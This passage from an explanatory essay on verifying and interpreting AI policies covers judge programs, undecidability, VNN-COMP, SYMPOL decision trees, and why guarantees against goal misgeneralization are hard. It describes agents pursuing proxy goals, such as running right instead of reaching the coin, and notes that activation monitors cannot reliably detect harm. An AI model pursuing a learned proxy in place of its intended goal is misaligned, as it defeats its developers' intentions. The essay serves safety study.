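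Melo and colleagues also describe a design that needs no such search. A separate program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so the combined system never produces an output the judge rejects. This works well for a rule such as "never exceed this speed". It is less useful against goal misgeneralization, because running right is acceptable at almost every step of CoinRun. The judge would have to detect when running right means abandoning the coin, which requires a correct account of the true goal in new levels. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

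Undecidability can return when an agent runs in a loop. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a network only four units wide can simulate any computer program if it runs repeatedly on its own output. The construction stores the program's memory in the digits of the network's inputs, so it needs unlimited precision and unlimited time. Real agents have neither, and a developer can make the question decidable again by stopping the agent after a fixed number of steps.

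Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that stops the agent or a utility function with a penalty that grows over time. A counter outside the network is safer here because it stops the agent whatever its goal. A time penalty in the reward influences only what the agent learns, so an agent that learned another goal might keep going.

### Is alignment unsolvable?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, draws on these results to argue that nobody can in general guarantee that a complex system will meet even a precise target in open-ended deployment. Verification is undecidable for sufficiently expressive programs. For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For one type of transformer, the architecture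 behind language models, the worst case is harder still.

Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results and that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, but defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases.

This defence confuses the worst situation that an agent may meet with the worst agent that a proof method may have to handle. A guarantee for one agent has to cover only the first. The undecidability results concern the second, so a developer could still prove that a particular small agent reaches the coin in every level of a finite game, just as programmers can prove that particular programs are correct.

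Großmann has a stronger objection to proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantees in these proposals depend on the world model and the specification, and an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a strong assumption. Faster computers or better proof methods would not remove this problem. This dependence limits where a guarantee applies, much as Theorem 2 on minimax regret applies only to levels the adversary can produce. A limited guarantee may still be useful.

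### What it costs to verify a network

A verifier usually starts by calculating the range of values that each unit in the network could take over a set of inputs. If every output in the resulting range is acceptable, the property holds. If not, the verifier splits the inputs into smaller sets, or treats a unit's positive and zero cases separately, and repeats the calculation.

Suppose two units both copy an input x between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only each unit's range can prove only that it lies between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of x into halves narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5, and proving that the output stays within 0.01 of 0 takes 100 pieces. If ten inputs each had to be split into 100 pieces, there would be 10²⁰ combinations to check. Modern verifiers also track relationships between units, which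 would solve this example immediately, but large networks can still require a lot of splitting.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems that current tools attempt. Each of the 3,618 problems pairs a network with a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A typical condition is that no small change to a given image alters its classification. The time limits average about two and a half minutes per problem. A tool loses 150 points for an incorrect answer and gains 10 for a correct one.

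The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest appears in 18 problems, with a total time limit of six hours. Gopher, the language model whose output included the question "What's 6?", is about 2,000 times larger than that network. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

Verification tools may improve quickly. The tool vibecheck, which finished second of 13, took its developers two months to build with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. But a verifier's answer can be less certain than it looks, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its numbers. A property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may therefore fail in practice.

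For goal misgeneralization, stating the property to be verified may be harder than proving it. In CoinRun, the property might be that the agent reaches the coin from the start of every solvable level. To prove this, a verifier would need an exact description of the game and have to follow the game and the network together over many steps. The verification tool CORA can do this for some controllers, such as one that keeps a car at a safe distance for a certain period. But a safe distance is easy to write as a formula, while "the coin" is much harder to define in pixels, and a definition learned from the original training levels could confuse the coin with the end of the level.

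### Reading the policy

If a policy is simple enough, a developer may be able to see what it does by reading it. One example is a decision tree, which chooses an action by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the observation.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method for training decision trees directly by reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on DistShift, a small grid with the goal always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. The tree solved this task consistently. The researchers read the tree and found that the agent had essentially learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall.

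These rules were enough to reach the goal in the training layout, but they clearly did not make the agent look for it. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did agents controlled by neural networks. After retraining with random positions, the tree included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the new layouts.

The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but it differs from CoinRun because an agent that gets stuck has lost at least some of its competence, and wall-following may be better described as a fixed habit than as a goal. The example shows that inspection can reveal a dangerous shortcut before any test does. But the researchers knew what to look for, because they were using an environment designed to expose such failures.

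A decision tree also makes proof easier. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, including about 25 endpoints, and each endpoint produces the same output for every observation that reaches it. A developer can therefore check every endpoint, but predicting a whole episode still requires a model of the environment.

This clarity can reduce performance. In a simulated lunar landing task, SYMPOL's tree scored −57 and a neural network scored 241. Marton (2026) notes in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that tree-based models have significant limitations with images and text, which many current AI systems work with.

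Developers could instead train a network and then fit a tree that imitates it, but the copy may behave differently. In a pendulum-balancing task, the network scored −191 and the better of two tree copies scored lower, at −854. Anyone who read that copy would have learned about a different policy from the network's. SYMPOL avoids this problem because the tree is the policy the agent uses.

### Reading a large network

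Reading a network's world model and goal could answer questions that observing its behaviour does not. An observer who knew which of the two medical models the AI had learned, and that the AI valued the marker, could predict which treatment it would choose for patients on the second drug.

To support a guarantee, an interpretation would have to match the network's behaviour in every situation the guarantee covers, or come with a proved limit on the difference. It would also have to account for every part of the network that can affect behaviour, because finding a part that responds to coins does not rule out another that sends the agent to the wall in certain levels. Finally, it would have to be simple enough for a person or a verifier to work out what the agent will do over a whole episode.

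Current methods for large networks mostly provide measurements on sample inputs, which do not bound errors on new ones. In 2026, for example, Heidari and colleagues and Gorbett and colleagues measured the accuracy of their probes this way. In November 2026, Großmann included monitors that read internal activity among the methods that cannot reliably detect harm.

Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to interpret a network after training. For CoinRun, a developer might use a short, readable program to choose the target and a network to move the agent towards it. A proof about the program could show that the agent always aims for whatever the program identifies as the coin. The developer would still need evidence that the system recognises coins correctly and that the network can get the agent to them.
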